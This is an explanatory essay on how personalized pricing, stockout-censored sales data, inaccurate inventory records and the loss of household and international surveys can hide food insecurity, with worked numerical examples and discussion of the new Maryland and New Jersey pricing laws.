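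Retailers have experimented with prices in physical shops for years. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities*, analyze 389,890 random prices that a Midwestern grocer tried in 82 stores over 35 weeks. They find that prices in ordinary sales records vary too little to show how customers respond to them, which is why companies experiment. However, customers at the same shelf in a physical shop all see the same price.

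Instacart ended the tests on December 22, 2025, two weeks after the investigation appeared. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* adds that retailers and food brands can still test promotions and discounts on the platform. Instacart had told the investigators that brands may use behavioral data to choose these offers. A discount for some customers can have the same effect as a higher price for the rest. In one test, every shopper paid $4.99 for the same ketchup, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59.

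### Who would pay more if prices varied

Charging everyone the same price can also hurt poor people. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, in *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), found that most American grocery chains charge nearly the same price in all their stores, although their customers differ greatly in income and in how many other shops they can use. They estimate that the typical chain gives up about $16 million a year in profit by doing this. Uniform prices may also significantly raise what poorer households pay relative to richer ones, compared with what each would pay if every store charged its most profitable price.

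The reason is that shoppers in poorer areas usually react more strongly to prices. If each 1% rise in price reduces sales by ε%, the most profitable price for a product that costs the shop c is

p = c × ε ÷ (ε − 1).

The table applies this to a product that costs the shop $2 and now sells everywhere for $3.15. The values of ε are invented.

| Shoppers | ε | Most profitable price | Change from $3.15 |
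|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer area with several shops | 3 | $3.00 | −5% |
| Richer area with several shops | 2.5 | $3.33 | +6% |
| People who cannot reach another shop | 2 | $4.00 | +27% |

Tailored prices would help most people in the poorer area but hurt those who have no alternative, some of whom are also poor. Chains that set one price per store cannot easily separate these groups, but personal data could make this possible. Groundwork Collaborative reports that Instacart advertised tools for targeting offers based on factors including how close a customer is to a competing store. A program that maximizes profit would charge more to housebound customers with no other shop, even if it had not been designed to target vulnerable people.

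It is an open question whether this has made anyone hungry. The gasoline, shelf-label and Instacart studies measured prices or margins, not food insecurity, so the link to hunger is inferred from household budgets rather than observed. To test it, researchers would need to know when each chain began using pricing software and compare food insecurity among its customers before and after. Companies rarely publish those dates, so the German researchers had to infer them.

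### Laws against personal pricing

In April 2026, Maryland became the first American state to restrict personalized pricing of groceries. The law took effect on October 1, according to Ceryanek's *Two new Maryland laws take effect*. It forbids delivery platforms and food shops of at least 15,000 square feet (1,400 square meters) from using a customer's personal data to charge that customer more for most groceries. Lawmakers dropped a broader rule that would have covered prices that vary with demand within a single day, according to the drafting history of Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 895*.

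The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Food Retailers and Third-Party Delivery Service Providers* (2026) lists nine exceptions to the law. Shops may still offer promotions, loyalty prices and subscription prices, as well as special prices for customers who agree to share their data. They may also charge different prices in different places if costs, supply or demand differ. Only the state can enforce the law. It must first give a company 45 days to correct a violation, after which fines can reach $10,000, or $25,000 for repeat violations.

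Consumer groups consider the law too weak. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* points out that the law bans only higher prices but defines no standard price, so a shop could raise its list price and call everything else a discount. It also says that the ban protects individuals but not narrow groups, such as people over 70 who live alone and far from other shops. Morgan Lewis' *Maryland Enacts HB 895, Becoming First State to Restrict Personalized Pricing* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets the ban as covering groups too. A court may have to decide whether groups are covered, which matters most for the customers in the last row of the table.

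DLA Piper's *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) summarizes business objections to the law. Trade groups say that it could discourage personal coupons and markdowns on food close to its date, and that shops may respond with uniform but higher prices. The markdown objection is weak, because a discount sticker on milk near its date uses no personal data and the law exempts temporary discounts. The objection about uniform prices is stronger, given DellaVigna and Gentzkow's findings, though the law's exceptions still let shops charge less in poorer areas. Critics also say that nobody has observed the harm in a market as competitive as groceries.

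The law would probably not have stopped Instacart's tests if, as the company says, it assigned prices at random. The law's effect on Maryland's food prices is still unknown. A company that received a notice on the first day would have had until mid-November to comply, so enforcement could have begun a few weeks ago at the earliest.

More than 40 bills on the subject had appeared in American states by May 2026. New Jersey passed a stricter law in July. It bans pricing based on personal data collected online or through cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports that the state also barred shops from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year. The pause gives lawmakers time to write rules before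 the labels spread, but it delays the quick markdowns that make fresh food cheaper.

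## Shortages that sales data miss

A till records a sale only if a customer wants the product and the shop has it. If D is the number of units customers want and S is the stock, then

recorded sales = min(D, S).

When customers want 140 cartons of milk and the shelf holds 100, the till records 100 sales but not the demand for the other 40. Statisticians call this censored demand, because the sales record gives only a minimum for the true amount. Software that treats sales as demand will then order too little, and the smaller order can leave even more demand unrecorded.

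### How orders spiral down

Suppose daily demand for a fresh product is 60, 100 or 140 units with equal chance, and the store throws away unsold units each day. Every several weeks, it resets its daily order to its average daily sales over that period. With an order of 100, it sells 60 units on a third of days and 100 on the rest, an average of 86.7. The next orders are 86.7, 77.8 and 71.9. For an order of Q units between 60 and 100, the next order is 20 + 2Q/3, so the orders eventually settle at 60.

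At that point the store sells everything it orders, and its fill rate is 100% of recorded demand, but 40% of average demand goes unmet. The table shows what happens if the store orders its average sales plus a safety margin.

| Margin above average sales | Order settles at | Average recorded sales | Demand unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 40% |
| 10% | 82.5 | 75 | 25% |
| 20% | 106.7 | 88.9 | 11% |

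Safety stock therefore serves customers and also makes sales data a more accurate measure of demand. When a chain cuts its safety stock, products sell out more often, and its sales data miss more of the demand.

Much of the research on this spiral is about airlines. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) studies an airline that reserves seats for full-fare passengers based on past full-fare sales. Some passengers would pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can. Their choice lowers full-fare sales, so the airline reserves fewer seats and sells even more cheap tickets. In one example with 100 seats, the best plan was to reserve 95. The airline's mistaken model would have reserved 70 without any updates, but updating it with sales data moved the number to the worst possible level. Kleywegt and colleagues credit a 2001 simulation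 with demonstrating the effect.

In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) simulated a year of daily orders for a shop and compared ordinary exponential smoothing with a version that uses hourly sales and allows for stockouts. The service level in the table is the share of days on which the shop does not run out.

| Target service level | Achieved, ordinary forecast | Achieved, corrected forecast | Units of lost sales, ordinary | Units of lost sales, corrected |
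|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50.9% | 72.8% | 3,522 | 393 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 690 | 186 |
| 95% | 87.7% | 93.0% | 229 | 94 |
| 99% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 21 | 21 |

The spiral was severe only at the lowest target, which is closer to what a shop would choose for fresh food with thin margins. Pedregal and Trapero add that such a collapse is unrealistic because any inventory manager would step in.

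Staff who override ordering software can also make shortages worse. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines orders for packaged meat and ready meals at three stores of an upmarket European chain. Staff reduced the software's proposed order 14.6% of the time when the product had not recently run out, and 20.7% of the time when it had. Ordering software often adds an estimate of lost sales after a stockout, so its proposal can look too high to someone who sees only sales. Reductions made after a stockout were also more likely than other reductions to lead to a new stockout. In simulations using data from two other stores, blocking these reductions prevented some stockouts and added little inventory. In the laboratory tests in Rudi and Drake's *Observation Bias*, people who saw only sales also generally ordered less than those who saw demand.

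### Estimating the missing demand

The simplest way to correct sales data for shortages uses a stockout flag, a record of the hours when a product was unavailable. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives an example from an AI agent running a simulated produce business. The agent had sold 7.5 kg of potatoes on a day when they were out of stock for two of 16 hours, so it multiplied sales by 16/14 to estimate demand at about 8.5 kg. The day before, potatoes had been out of stock for all 16 hours, so there were no sales to scale up.

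This method assumes that customers buy at a steady rate all day. But shops tend to run out late in the day, and a stockout during the evening rush hides more demand than one in mid-afternoon. A better method estimates the usual hourly sales pattern from days when the product stayed in stock.

A shop that knows only its daily stock and sales can estimate demand with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study before it ends. Suppose the store in the first example stocks 100 units on 30 days and 150 on six. On the 30 days, it sells 60 units ten times and sells out 20 times. On the other six, it sells 60, 100 and 140 units twice each. Demand was therefore 60 on 12 of the 36 days and higher on the other 24. The store had enough stock to measure the higher demand on only four of those 24 days, and it was 100 twice and 140 twice. The method applies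 that even split to all 24 days, which gives the correct average demand of 100. The average of recorded sales is only 88.9.

Without the six days of high stock, the method could not distinguish a demand of 100 from a demand of 140. *The Data-Driven Censored Newsvendor Problem* (Hssaine and Sinclair, 2024) studies this limit, which no number of additional records can remove. A store whose orders have already fallen to 60 is in the worst position, because it sells out every day and its sales show only that demand is at least 60.

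A store can detect demand that its sales data miss by deliberately ordering too much now and then. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) calculates the worst-case extra cost of ordering from limited data rather than from the true pattern of demand. With 50 past records, including one deliberately high order cut this extra cost by about 23.5%, and including five cut it by about 61%. Without any high orders, the Kaplan–Meier method of estimating demand stopped improving after a few dozen records. Ordering extra tinned food costs little because the store can sell it later, but ordering extra fish creates more waste, so a manager under pressure to reduce waste has a reason not to try it.

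Even a good stockout log can support opposite decisions if managers chose the stock using information they did not record. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) gives the example of an item that sells either one unit or none in each period. The shop had none in stock 60% of the time, and when it did have stock, a customer wanted the item half the time. Demand was lower in the periods without stock if the manager tended to leave the shelf empty when they correctly expected no customers, but it may have been higher if the manager misjudged. Under the limits the paper assumes, the true chance that a customer wants the item in a given period could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At the paper's assumed costs, the shop should order the item if the chance is at the upper end but not if it is at the lower end, and more records of the same kind would not show which is right.

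Online grocers can avoid much of this problem by recording what customers try to buy. The data in *Dynamic Stochastic Inventory Management in E-Grocery Retailing* (2022) did not depend on how much the retailer had in stock. A physical shop has no similar record of a customer who leaves because a shelf is empty.

### How well the corrections work on fresh food

The most detailed public evidence comes from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer that delivers from small local warehouses. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides three months of the company's hourly sales and stockout records from 2024 for 863 perishable products at 898 sites. Fewer than 2% of products were out of stock after the 6 a.m. restocking, but 26% were by 8 p.m.

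A forecasting model trained on the raw sales predicted 7.4% too little overall and 11.5% too little for fast-selling products. After Wang and colleagues estimated the missing sales, the same model's overall forecasts were 0.6% to 2.8% too high, depending on the estimation method. Individual forecasts remained poor, with their average error falling only from about 32% of sales to 29%.

The researchers tested the estimates themselves by hiding sales from hours when products were in stock and having each method fill them in. The best method's errors added up to 27.6% of the hidden sales, though overestimates and underestimates mostly canceled out. *SupplyChain-JEPA* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test a model pretrained on ten other sources, including store sales, delivery records and simulations. The model's error was 39.9%, compared with 41.7% for an estimate based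 on similar past days. The study hid different hours and used few training examples, so its higher error does not mean that the newer model is worse than Wang's.

Neither test can measure demand during a real stockout, because nobody observed that demand. Products often run out because demand is unusually high, so a method that does well on ordinary hours may underestimate demand during stockouts.

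The corrections also save stores less money than the size of the bias might suggest. *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) simulated stockouts in five years of Walmart sales. In 10 of 12 settings, ignoring stockouts raised costs for the best type of model by 0.6% to 5.6%. In the other two, correcting for stockouts raised its costs by 1.4% and 4.8%. However, each model learned from a fixed history, so its mistakes could not affect later data as they do in a spiral.

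Current methods can remove most of the average bias that drives the spiral if the store keeps good stockout records. They do worst on slow-selling products. On Dingdong's slow sellers, the method that had best estimated demand during stockouts turned a forecast that was 1.7% too low into one that was 7.8% too high. Small rural shops sell most products slowly, so the corrections may be least reliable where customers have the fewest other places to shop.

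### Stock that exists only in the records

A stockout flag does not work if the database shows stock that is not there. Suppose a store's software reorders beans when the recorded stock falls to five tins, and a thief takes the last eight. Nobody can buy beans from an empty shelf, so the record stays at eight and the software never orders more. The sales data then show zero sales of a product that appears to be in stock. These zeros look like a lack of demand, and a correction for stockouts would not adjust them.

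Errors in stock records are common. In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) compared nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one retailer with physical counts and found that 65% were wrong. In *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, Rekik, Oliva and colleagues (2025) found that 64.7% were wrong in 11 stores of a British supermarket chain. In that chain, 39.4% of records showed more stock than the store had and 25.3% showed less. Records for perishable products were less accurate than others, partly because staff handle these products more often and have to remove expired ones.

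Rekik and colleagues then had one store count all its stock and compared its sales with those of a similar store over the next two months. Sales rose by about 11%, entirely because of products whose records had shown too much stock. One pair of stores is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and the counting team also tidied the store and returned misplaced goods. ECR Retail Loss's *Fix Broken Inventory Records to Grow Sales by 11%* puts the possible gain at 4–8%, based on earlier work with eight retailers. Some of the extra sales probably came from other products or shops, so the increase does not measure how much more food people had.

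A cheaper check is to look for unusually long runs of days without a sale. If a product sells two units a day on average and customers arrive at random, the chance of selling none for three days is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400, so a gap that long is a reason to check the shelf. For a product that sells once every ten days on average, the chance is 74%, so three days without a sale are almost no evidence of a shortage. Rekik and colleagues describe an earlier field experiment in which such checks raised sales of eight products.

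### Shortages that shoppers and price indices miss

When a product is missing, many shoppers buy something similar. Suppose 100 customers want a $1 pack of pasta and the shop has 40. Of the 60 who miss out, 30 buy a $1.60 brand and 30 go without. The till records 40 sales of the cheap pasta and 30 extra sales of the expensive one. Software that treats these sales as demand will order less of the cheap brand and more of the expensive one.

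The price index may not change, because neither brand's price has, even though the 30 customers who switched are paying 60% more. If the cheap pasta is missing when the price collector visits, the statistical agency usually estimates its price from similar products. If the shop permanently stops selling it, the agency chooses a replacement and may attribute some or all of the price difference to better quality, which keeps that part out of the index.

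A shop can also lower its stockout rate by dropping products that are out of stock. If 50 of its 1,000 products are missing, the rate is 5%. Removing 40 of those 50 from its product list cuts the rate to about 1%, although customers find the same food on the shelves. This is why pandemic researchers counted discontinued products as well as temporary stockouts.

Shoppers may also miss a shortage, because staff often pull the remaining packs to the front and spread them across the gaps. A shelf that once held five kinds of rice can look full with two. Shops do this mainly to look tidy, and it does little harm if the remaining rice is as cheap as the kinds that ran out. But if only expensive kinds remain, the full shelf can hide a shortage that matters a great deal to a poor family.

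### People who have stopped buying

Correcting sales data for stockouts cannot reveal people who need food but can't afford it. In the earlier two-town example, town B needed 100 tonnes of food a week and could pay for 40. If the town's shop stocked 50 tonnes a week, it would never run out, and even a perfect correction would estimate demand at 40 tonnes. The shop's data also can't distinguish a household that has cut back on food to pay the rent from one that is on holiday or has started shopping elsewhere.

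Household surveys can ask people directly. Other organizations hold data that could help, but each has gaps.

| Data | Who holds them | What they could reveal | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty-card purchases | Grocers | Households that buy less or cheaper food before payday | Food from other shops, and often household size |
| Income and benefit records | Tax and welfare agencies | Households with too little income for rent and food | Debts, unreported work and help from relatives |
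| Requests for food aid, including refusals | Charities | People who sought help, and where supplies ran out | People who never asked |
| Children's growth records | Clinics and health agencies | Lasting effects of a poor diet | Adults, and recent hunger |

Combining these records would reveal more than any one of them, but it would also create detailed files on poor families. A grocer could use these files to set personalized prices, so it would be safer for an independent body to hold them.

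In an experiment similar to deliberate over-ordering, a shop could also give food vouchers to randomly chosen loyalty-card customers and compare their purchases with everyone else's. If the voucher recipients bought much more bread, milk and vegetables, and had not just moved their shopping from another store, lack of money had probably been limiting what they bought. The shop would have little commercial reason to try this, because the extra demand would disappear when the vouchers ran out.

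## Hunger that public statistics miss

Shops have no record of people who cannot afford food, so governments learn about hunger mainly from the press, relief workers and household surveys. Sen argues that such knowledge can itself prevent famine, because an elected government loses support when voters see it let people starve.

### Famine, newspapers and elections

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen wrote that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. He argued that a free press tells officials what is happening in remote districts, and voters can punish those who ignore it. That threat is usually enough to make governments act, he argued, because preventing a famine is cheap. Famines rarely affect more than 5–10% of a population, mostly poor people who earn a very small part of the national income. A government can replace much of their lost income by hiring them for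 public works.

Sen mainly compares China and India. By his estimate, famine killed nearly 30 million people in China between 1958 and 1961, while local officials sent Beijing falsified harvest reports and the ruling party controlled the press. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947 but no famine on that scale. Sen also points to Bengal in 1943, where *The Statesman*, a Calcutta newspaper, broke a long official silence by publishing photographs of starving people.

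*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) tested part of this theory on 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When food production fell by 10%, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed about 1% more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3% more. This pattern fits Sen's account, though states with more newspaper readers may also have been better run in other ways.

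Famines have occurred under elected governments, which challenges Amartya Sen's claim that functioning democracies prevent them. Bangladesh held an election the year before its 1974 famine. In 1988, war caused a famine in southern Sudan under an elected government in Khartoum. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 also had elected governments when people died in food crises. Sen's defenders reply that these democracies were not functioning properly, or that the smaller crises were not famines. These replies have some merit, but if every failure disqualifies the democracy, no evidence could count against the claim. Sudan's famine suggests a narrower claim, that elections protect people whose deaths matter to the voters a government depends on.

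Sen says that democracy does much less about chronic hunger than about famine. He and Dreze calculated in 1989 that India had about 3.9 million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. Over eight years that comes to 31 million, more than their estimate for the Chinese famine. These deaths were spread out, many were from poor diets and untreated illness, and few made the news. A regular survey measures this kind of hardship, so newspapers can report the figure and voters can compare it with the previous year's.

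### The end of the American household survey

The United States had a national measure of food insecurity for 30 years. Each December, the Census Bureau asked roughly 40,000 households the Department of Agriculture's food security questions. The last report, published on December 30, 2025, estimated that 13.7% of households, or 18.3 million, were food insecure in 2024. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, 5.4% of households had very low food security, and neither figure differed significantly from the year before.

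The USDA (2025) called the reports "redundant, costly, politicized, and extraneous" in its September 2025 announcement, but gave no figure for the survey's cost. It said that food insecurity had stayed "virtually unchanged" although spending on SNAP benefits rose by more than 87% between 2019 and 2023. It promised to use more timely and accurate data instead.

Food insecurity rose from 10.5% of households in 2019 to 13.5% in 2023, so the claim that nothing had changed is wrong for the years the department chose. Meerdink notes in *Washington is ending its 30-year Food Insecurity Report* that the claim is true only when comparing 2024 with 2023. A sceptic of SNAP could still ask why hardship grew along with spending, a question nobody could ask without the survey. Part of the answer is that food prices also rose.

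The charge that the survey was political has more substance, though it applies to how people quoted the survey. Rachidi and Gundersen (2026), in *The End of the Food Security Supplement in the Current Population Survey*, object to politicians and charities who say that one in five American children goes hungry. In 2024, 19.5% of children lived in food-insecure households, but only 0.9% lived in households where the children themselves had very low food security. Rachidi works at AEI, a conservative think tank, and she and Gundersen want to bring the survey back and focus the annual report on the severe cases. CSIS's *The Last U.S. Hunger Data* adds that the survey grew out of a law signed by a Republican president, and that its finding that food insecurity did not rise in 2020 reflected well on the first Trump administration.

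Rachidi and Gundersen also use college students as an example of how a national benchmark can check other estimates. Several studies had reported that more than half of college students were food insecure. Those estimates were so high mostly because few students replied and those who did were not typical. The federal survey put the rate among full-time students aged 18 to 25 at 9.1% to 9.9%. By then, California and New Jersey had started campus programs.

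Critics find the timing suspicious because the president had signed a law cutting SNAP in July 2025, two months before the announcement. McConnell, in *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2024, Administration Ends Data Collection*, infers that the administration did not want to measure the effects of the cuts. The department has never said so, and the motive remains unproven. The government canceled the December 2025 interviews, which would have covered the first months of the cuts and a delay in benefits that November. Restoring the survey would not recover the data for that year, because the questions ask about the previous 12 months.

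### What has replaced it

Other surveys continue. The table uses results from FRAC (2026), the Urban Institute's *Food Insecurity Remained High in 2025, As Safety Net Cuts Loom* (2026), Purdue University (2026), Horsley's *More people are going hungry now* (2026), and *3 in 10 Black adults say they ran short of money* (2026).

| Survey | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| USDA household survey | December 2024 | 13.7% of households food insecure at some time in the year |
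| Census Bureau's short survey | June 2025 | 18 million households without enough to eat in the past week |
| Urban Institute | December 2025 | 24.2% of adults reported household food insecurity in the past year |
| Purdue University | February 2026 | 13% food insecure |
| Federal Reserve Bank of New York | February 2026 | 10% of families missed meals, compared with 4% in 2020 |
| Gallup | Published November 2026 | 18% of adults could not afford food they needed at some time in the past year |

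The Urban Institute's figure is 11 points higher than Purdue's. That gap is more than twice as large as any change in the official rate between 2001 and 2024, when the rate stayed between 10.2% and 14.9%. The Census Bureau's result is hard to believe alongside the official one. It estimates that 18 million households were short of food in a single week, while the USDA survey found 7.2 million that had cut back on eating at any time in 2024. The Census Bureau asks a single question, and its response rate is between 1% and 10%, compared with 74% for the USDA survey in 2023, according to CSIS.

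A survey can still show a trend if it keeps asking the same questions in the same way. The New York result is therefore some evidence that hunger has grown since 2020, though aid was unusually generous that year. Small samples make trends harder to detect. Purdue interviews about 1,200 adults a month, and its rate fell from 15% in January to 13% in February, but chance alone would often produce a two-point difference between samples of that size.

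State figures and data on children have suffered most. The University of Michigan's long-running family panel provides national figures but not state ones, and surveys its families only every two years. The University of Washington's *Washington households continue to face food insecurity* describes a survey of 5,717 households that was not designed to estimate a statewide rate. *Trump cut to food security survey could make measuring US hunger harder* (Douglas, 2026) reports that Maine passed a law in March to run its own survey and expects a first report by early 2027. A former head of the federal report told Douglas that nobody is now monitoring food insecurity among American children.

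### Why aid recipients are a poor measure

The government still counts everyone who gets SNAP. *Map shows where new food stamp rules could hit hardest* (Higham, 2026) reports that the number fell from about 41.6 million in July 2025 to just over 36 million a year later. Someone who knew only those numbers might conclude that need had fallen by 13%.

The number of recipients is

recipients = people in need × share who are eligible × share of those who enroll

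if only people in need can qualify. While the rules stay the same, the count tends to rise and fall with need, which made it a useful signal in past recessions. It loses that meaning when eligibility changes. Suppose 50 million people need help, 80% of them are eligible and 82% of those enroll, for a total of 32.8 million recipients. If need then grows to 53 million while new rules cut eligibility to 70%, the number of recipients falls to 30.4 million. Need has risen by 6% and the count has dropped by 7%.

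The 82% figure is the actual enrollment rate for 2018, according to FRAC's *A look at the eligibility-to-participation gap and possible causes*. Among people due only the minimum benefit, the rate was 26%, so the count was already missing many poor people before the cuts.

Some of the people who left SNAP may have found better jobs, and Higham notes that nobody has determined how much of the fall each policy caused. A USDA spokesperson told Douglas that SNAP numbers do not represent food insecurity. That is correct, and it is a good reason to have a survey. The gap between SNAP enrollment and actual need may soon grow. A rule the USDA proposed in November 2026 could remove another 6.3 million people from SNAP by 2029, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026).

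The USDA Economic Research Service warns that in some surveys as many as half of SNAP recipients misreport whether they receive benefits. Linking survey answers to benefit records would correct this, but only where both the answers and the records exist.

### How the world total fell by 30 million

International figures can also appear to improve when data are missing. The *2026 Global Report on Food Crises*, which FAO and WFP (2026) publish with other agencies, counts people in phase 3 or worse on the IPC scale or an equivalent scale.

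| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories with usable data | 53 | 47 |
| People in the areas analyzed | About 1.3 billion | About 1.16 billion |
| Share with high acute food insecurity | 22.7% | 22.9% |
| Number with high acute food insecurity | 296 million | 266 million |

The number of people counted as food insecure fell by 30 million because the analysis covered 140 million fewer people, which removed about 32 million (0.229 × 140 million) from the total. The share of people counted as food insecure rose, which added back about 2.6 million (0.002 × 1,300 million). FAO and WFP warn readers not to interpret the fall as an improvement.

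Of the 65 places selected for the report, 18 had no usable data. Eight were whole countries: Burkina Faso, the Republic of the Congo, Cuba, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Libya, Moldova and Venezuela. The other ten were populations of refugees, migrants or other displaced people in Algeria, Angola, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ecuador, Iran, Peru, Rwanda, Togo and Türkiye. The previous report had included Burkina Faso, the Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and the displaced populations in Algeria and Ecuador, which together had more than 27 million acutely food-insecure people.

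The small rise in the share is not a reliable trend either. If those five account for most of the missing 140 million people, about 19% of those people were acutely food insecure in 2024. That is below the average, so dropping them would by itself raise the overall share. A fairer comparison uses only places with similar data in both years. Across 30 such countries and territories, the changes listed in the report add up to a net fall of about 2.6 million in the number of acutely food-insecure people. The number fell by 7.6 million in Bangladesh, and without that drop the total would have risen by about 5 million.

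Recipient counts can also miss hunger. A country can enter the report if enough of its people receive emergency aid. The Gambia fell below that threshold because fewer people got aid than planned, which FAO and WFP say may have been due to a lack of money rather than a lack of need.

FAO and the World Food Programme (WFP) blame these gaps on governments that would not let agencies collect or share data, shortages of money, and the low priority given to data collection. Software did not cause the gaps. WFP did 800,000 survey interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that FEWS NET, the American-funded famine warning service, was offline from January to June 2025 after the United States paused foreign aid. In March 2026, only two of the 18 countries in a West and Central African assessment had newly collected data to support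 it.

Models can help measure such a gap. The World Bank combined the report's country list with its own estimates, which rely partly on modeling, and put the number of people in crisis in the countries without usable data at about 44 million. That would be 13% of an estimated total of 335 million.

### How a hunger nowcast works

A nowcast is a model's estimate of present conditions where no current survey exists. The World Food Programme developed nowcasts for its HungerMap, a public website that also shows its survey results. Martini, Bracci and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Machine learning can guide food security efforts when primary data are not available*.

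The model learns from past household surveys. Interviewers ask on how many of the last seven days a family ate each kind of food. Each number of days is multiplied by a weight for the food's nutritional value, and the results are added to give a score. Staples such as rice count 2 a day, beans and other pulses 3, vegetables 1, and oil 0.5. A family that ate rice every day, beans on two days, vegetables on three and oil on five scores 14 + 6 + 3 + 2.5 = 25.5. On the usual scale, a score of 35 or less means insufficient food consumption. Milk counts 4, so drinking it on three days would raise the family's score to 37.5, above the cutoff.

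Each row of the training data gives the share of people in one region with insufficient food consumption at the time of one survey, along with conditions such as rainfall, vegetation measured by satellite, deaths in fighting, food prices and the state of the economy. A model made of many decision trees learns which conditions tend to accompany higher or lower shares. It then uses current conditions to estimate the share in regions without a survey. A second model estimates how many people are coping in harmful ways, such as skipping meals or borrowing food.

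Martini and colleagues report that the models explained up to 81% of the variation in insufficient consumption and up to 73% of the variation in coping. These are good results for places that nobody can visit, but they are little evidence of how well a model detects change. Suppose regions' usual levels of hunger have a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and each region varies around its own level with a standard deviation of 9 points. The total variance is 18² + 9² = 405. A model that always predicted each region's usual level would explain 324 ÷ 405, or 80%, of the variance without detecting any change.

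### New places and sudden crises

Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) tested forecasts of change more directly in *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*. Their model used more than 20 kinds of data to forecast IPC phases and worked best up to three months ahead. At that range it caught 20% of the crises that began in herding areas and 20–50% of those in areas that mix herding with crops. At eight months, its forecasts were about as good as those of FEWS NET's analysts for these areas but clearly worse for crop-farming areas.

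Because the model detects only 20% of crises, the lack of a warning is weak evidence that a district is safe. If crises are about to begin in 10 of 100 districts and the model flags two of them with no false alarms, eight of the other 98 will still have a crisis. The risk in an unflagged district is therefore 8.2%, hardly lower than the 10% an official would have assumed without the model.

Predictions of food insecurity can fail in a sudden crisis, as they did during the pandemic. Rachidi and Gundersen recall that many researchers, including Gundersen, predicted a large rise in American food insecurity in 2020, some using the survey's past data. But no past recession had brought aid on the scale that kept the rate at 10.5%, and only the survey showed that the predictions were wrong.

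Conversely, models could now be underestimating hunger where food aid has been cut. Suppose 30% of a region's people ate too little in past droughts, when they received aid, and 45% do in an equally severe drought after aid cuts. A model that uses data on rain and prices but not rations would still estimate 30%. FAO and WFP report that funding for food in crisis countries has fallen back to its 2016–17 level, so models trained on the better-funded years since then may produce estimates that are too low. Nobody has yet measured the size of this error.

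Places without surveys are also unlikely to resemble places with them. Interviewers cannot reach a besieged town or a district that a government has closed, and phone surveys miss people who have no phone or no signal. A model trained on accessible places therefore has to estimate hunger under conditions that are rare in its training data. Data on prices and deaths tend to be scarce in the same places, because traders and reporters have left too.

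### As training surveys disappear

Fewer interviews make each survey a little less precise. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so if the World Food Programme spread its cut evenly, the error would grow by about 17% (√(1.1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 1.17). Stopping interviews altogether in some regions would do more harm, because there would be no recent interviews to correct the model's estimates there.

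Without new surveys, researchers also can't check the model, so its published accuracy stays at 81% even if its true accuracy has changed. Part of the input may also be an estimate, since the World Bank uses partly modeled food prices where official inflation data are missing. The latest poverty survey is more than five years old in six out of ten low- and middle-income economies. The World Bank's researchers, who produce such projections, write that "no amount of algorithmic sophistication" can make up for not knowing whether conditions are changing.

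The same problem now affects the United States. Feeding America's *Map the Meal Gap* estimates food insecurity in every county from figures such as unemployment and poverty, using their relationship to food insecurity in the federal survey. It can still produce county estimates, but there is no official measurement after 2024 to show whether the SNAP cuts have changed that relationship.

### Early warning and false reassurance

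The strength of a nowcast is speed. A program can update it daily at little cost, while a full IPC analysis takes weeks and many countries do only one or two a year. In February 2026, a frequent monitoring report that draws on the World Bank's data systems supported the first activation of Somalia's national preparedness plan. The activation released $50 million for early action, and other donors added to it. It isn't clear how much of the warning came from models rather than from people collecting prices and other data on the ground.

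A warning can be worth acting on even if it is often wrong. If early aid costs $10 million and prevents $40 million of later losses, sending it saves money on average whenever the chance of a crisis is above 25%. Aid sent on a model's alarms would therefore still save money if two out of three were false. Sending interviewers costs far less than sending aid, so an even less reliable alarm can justify a survey.

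The danger is that a model will underestimate hunger. A map with a color for every district looks complete, and a busy official may not notice which colors come from interviews and which from a model. If a district appears safe, an agency short of money has a reason to send neither food nor interviewers, and the model never gets the data that would correct it. Similarly, a shop may order too little because its records show only what it sold. Budgets are under pressure, but FAO and WFP do not report that any agency has canceled a survey for this reason, so the risk is still hypothetical.

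An estimate of food consumption also can't establish a famine, since a declaration depends on evidence of malnutrition and deaths. A government that wants to deny a famine could point to a reassuring map or an old survey. Printing the date of the last interview in each district on the map would make both harder to misuse.

Agencies could help keep the models accurate by sending some interviewers to randomly chosen places, including those the models rate as safe. Even when budgets are tight, this would mean spending money where hunger looks least likely, but it is the only way to find out how often the models miss hunger.

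## Exclusion and deprivation by design

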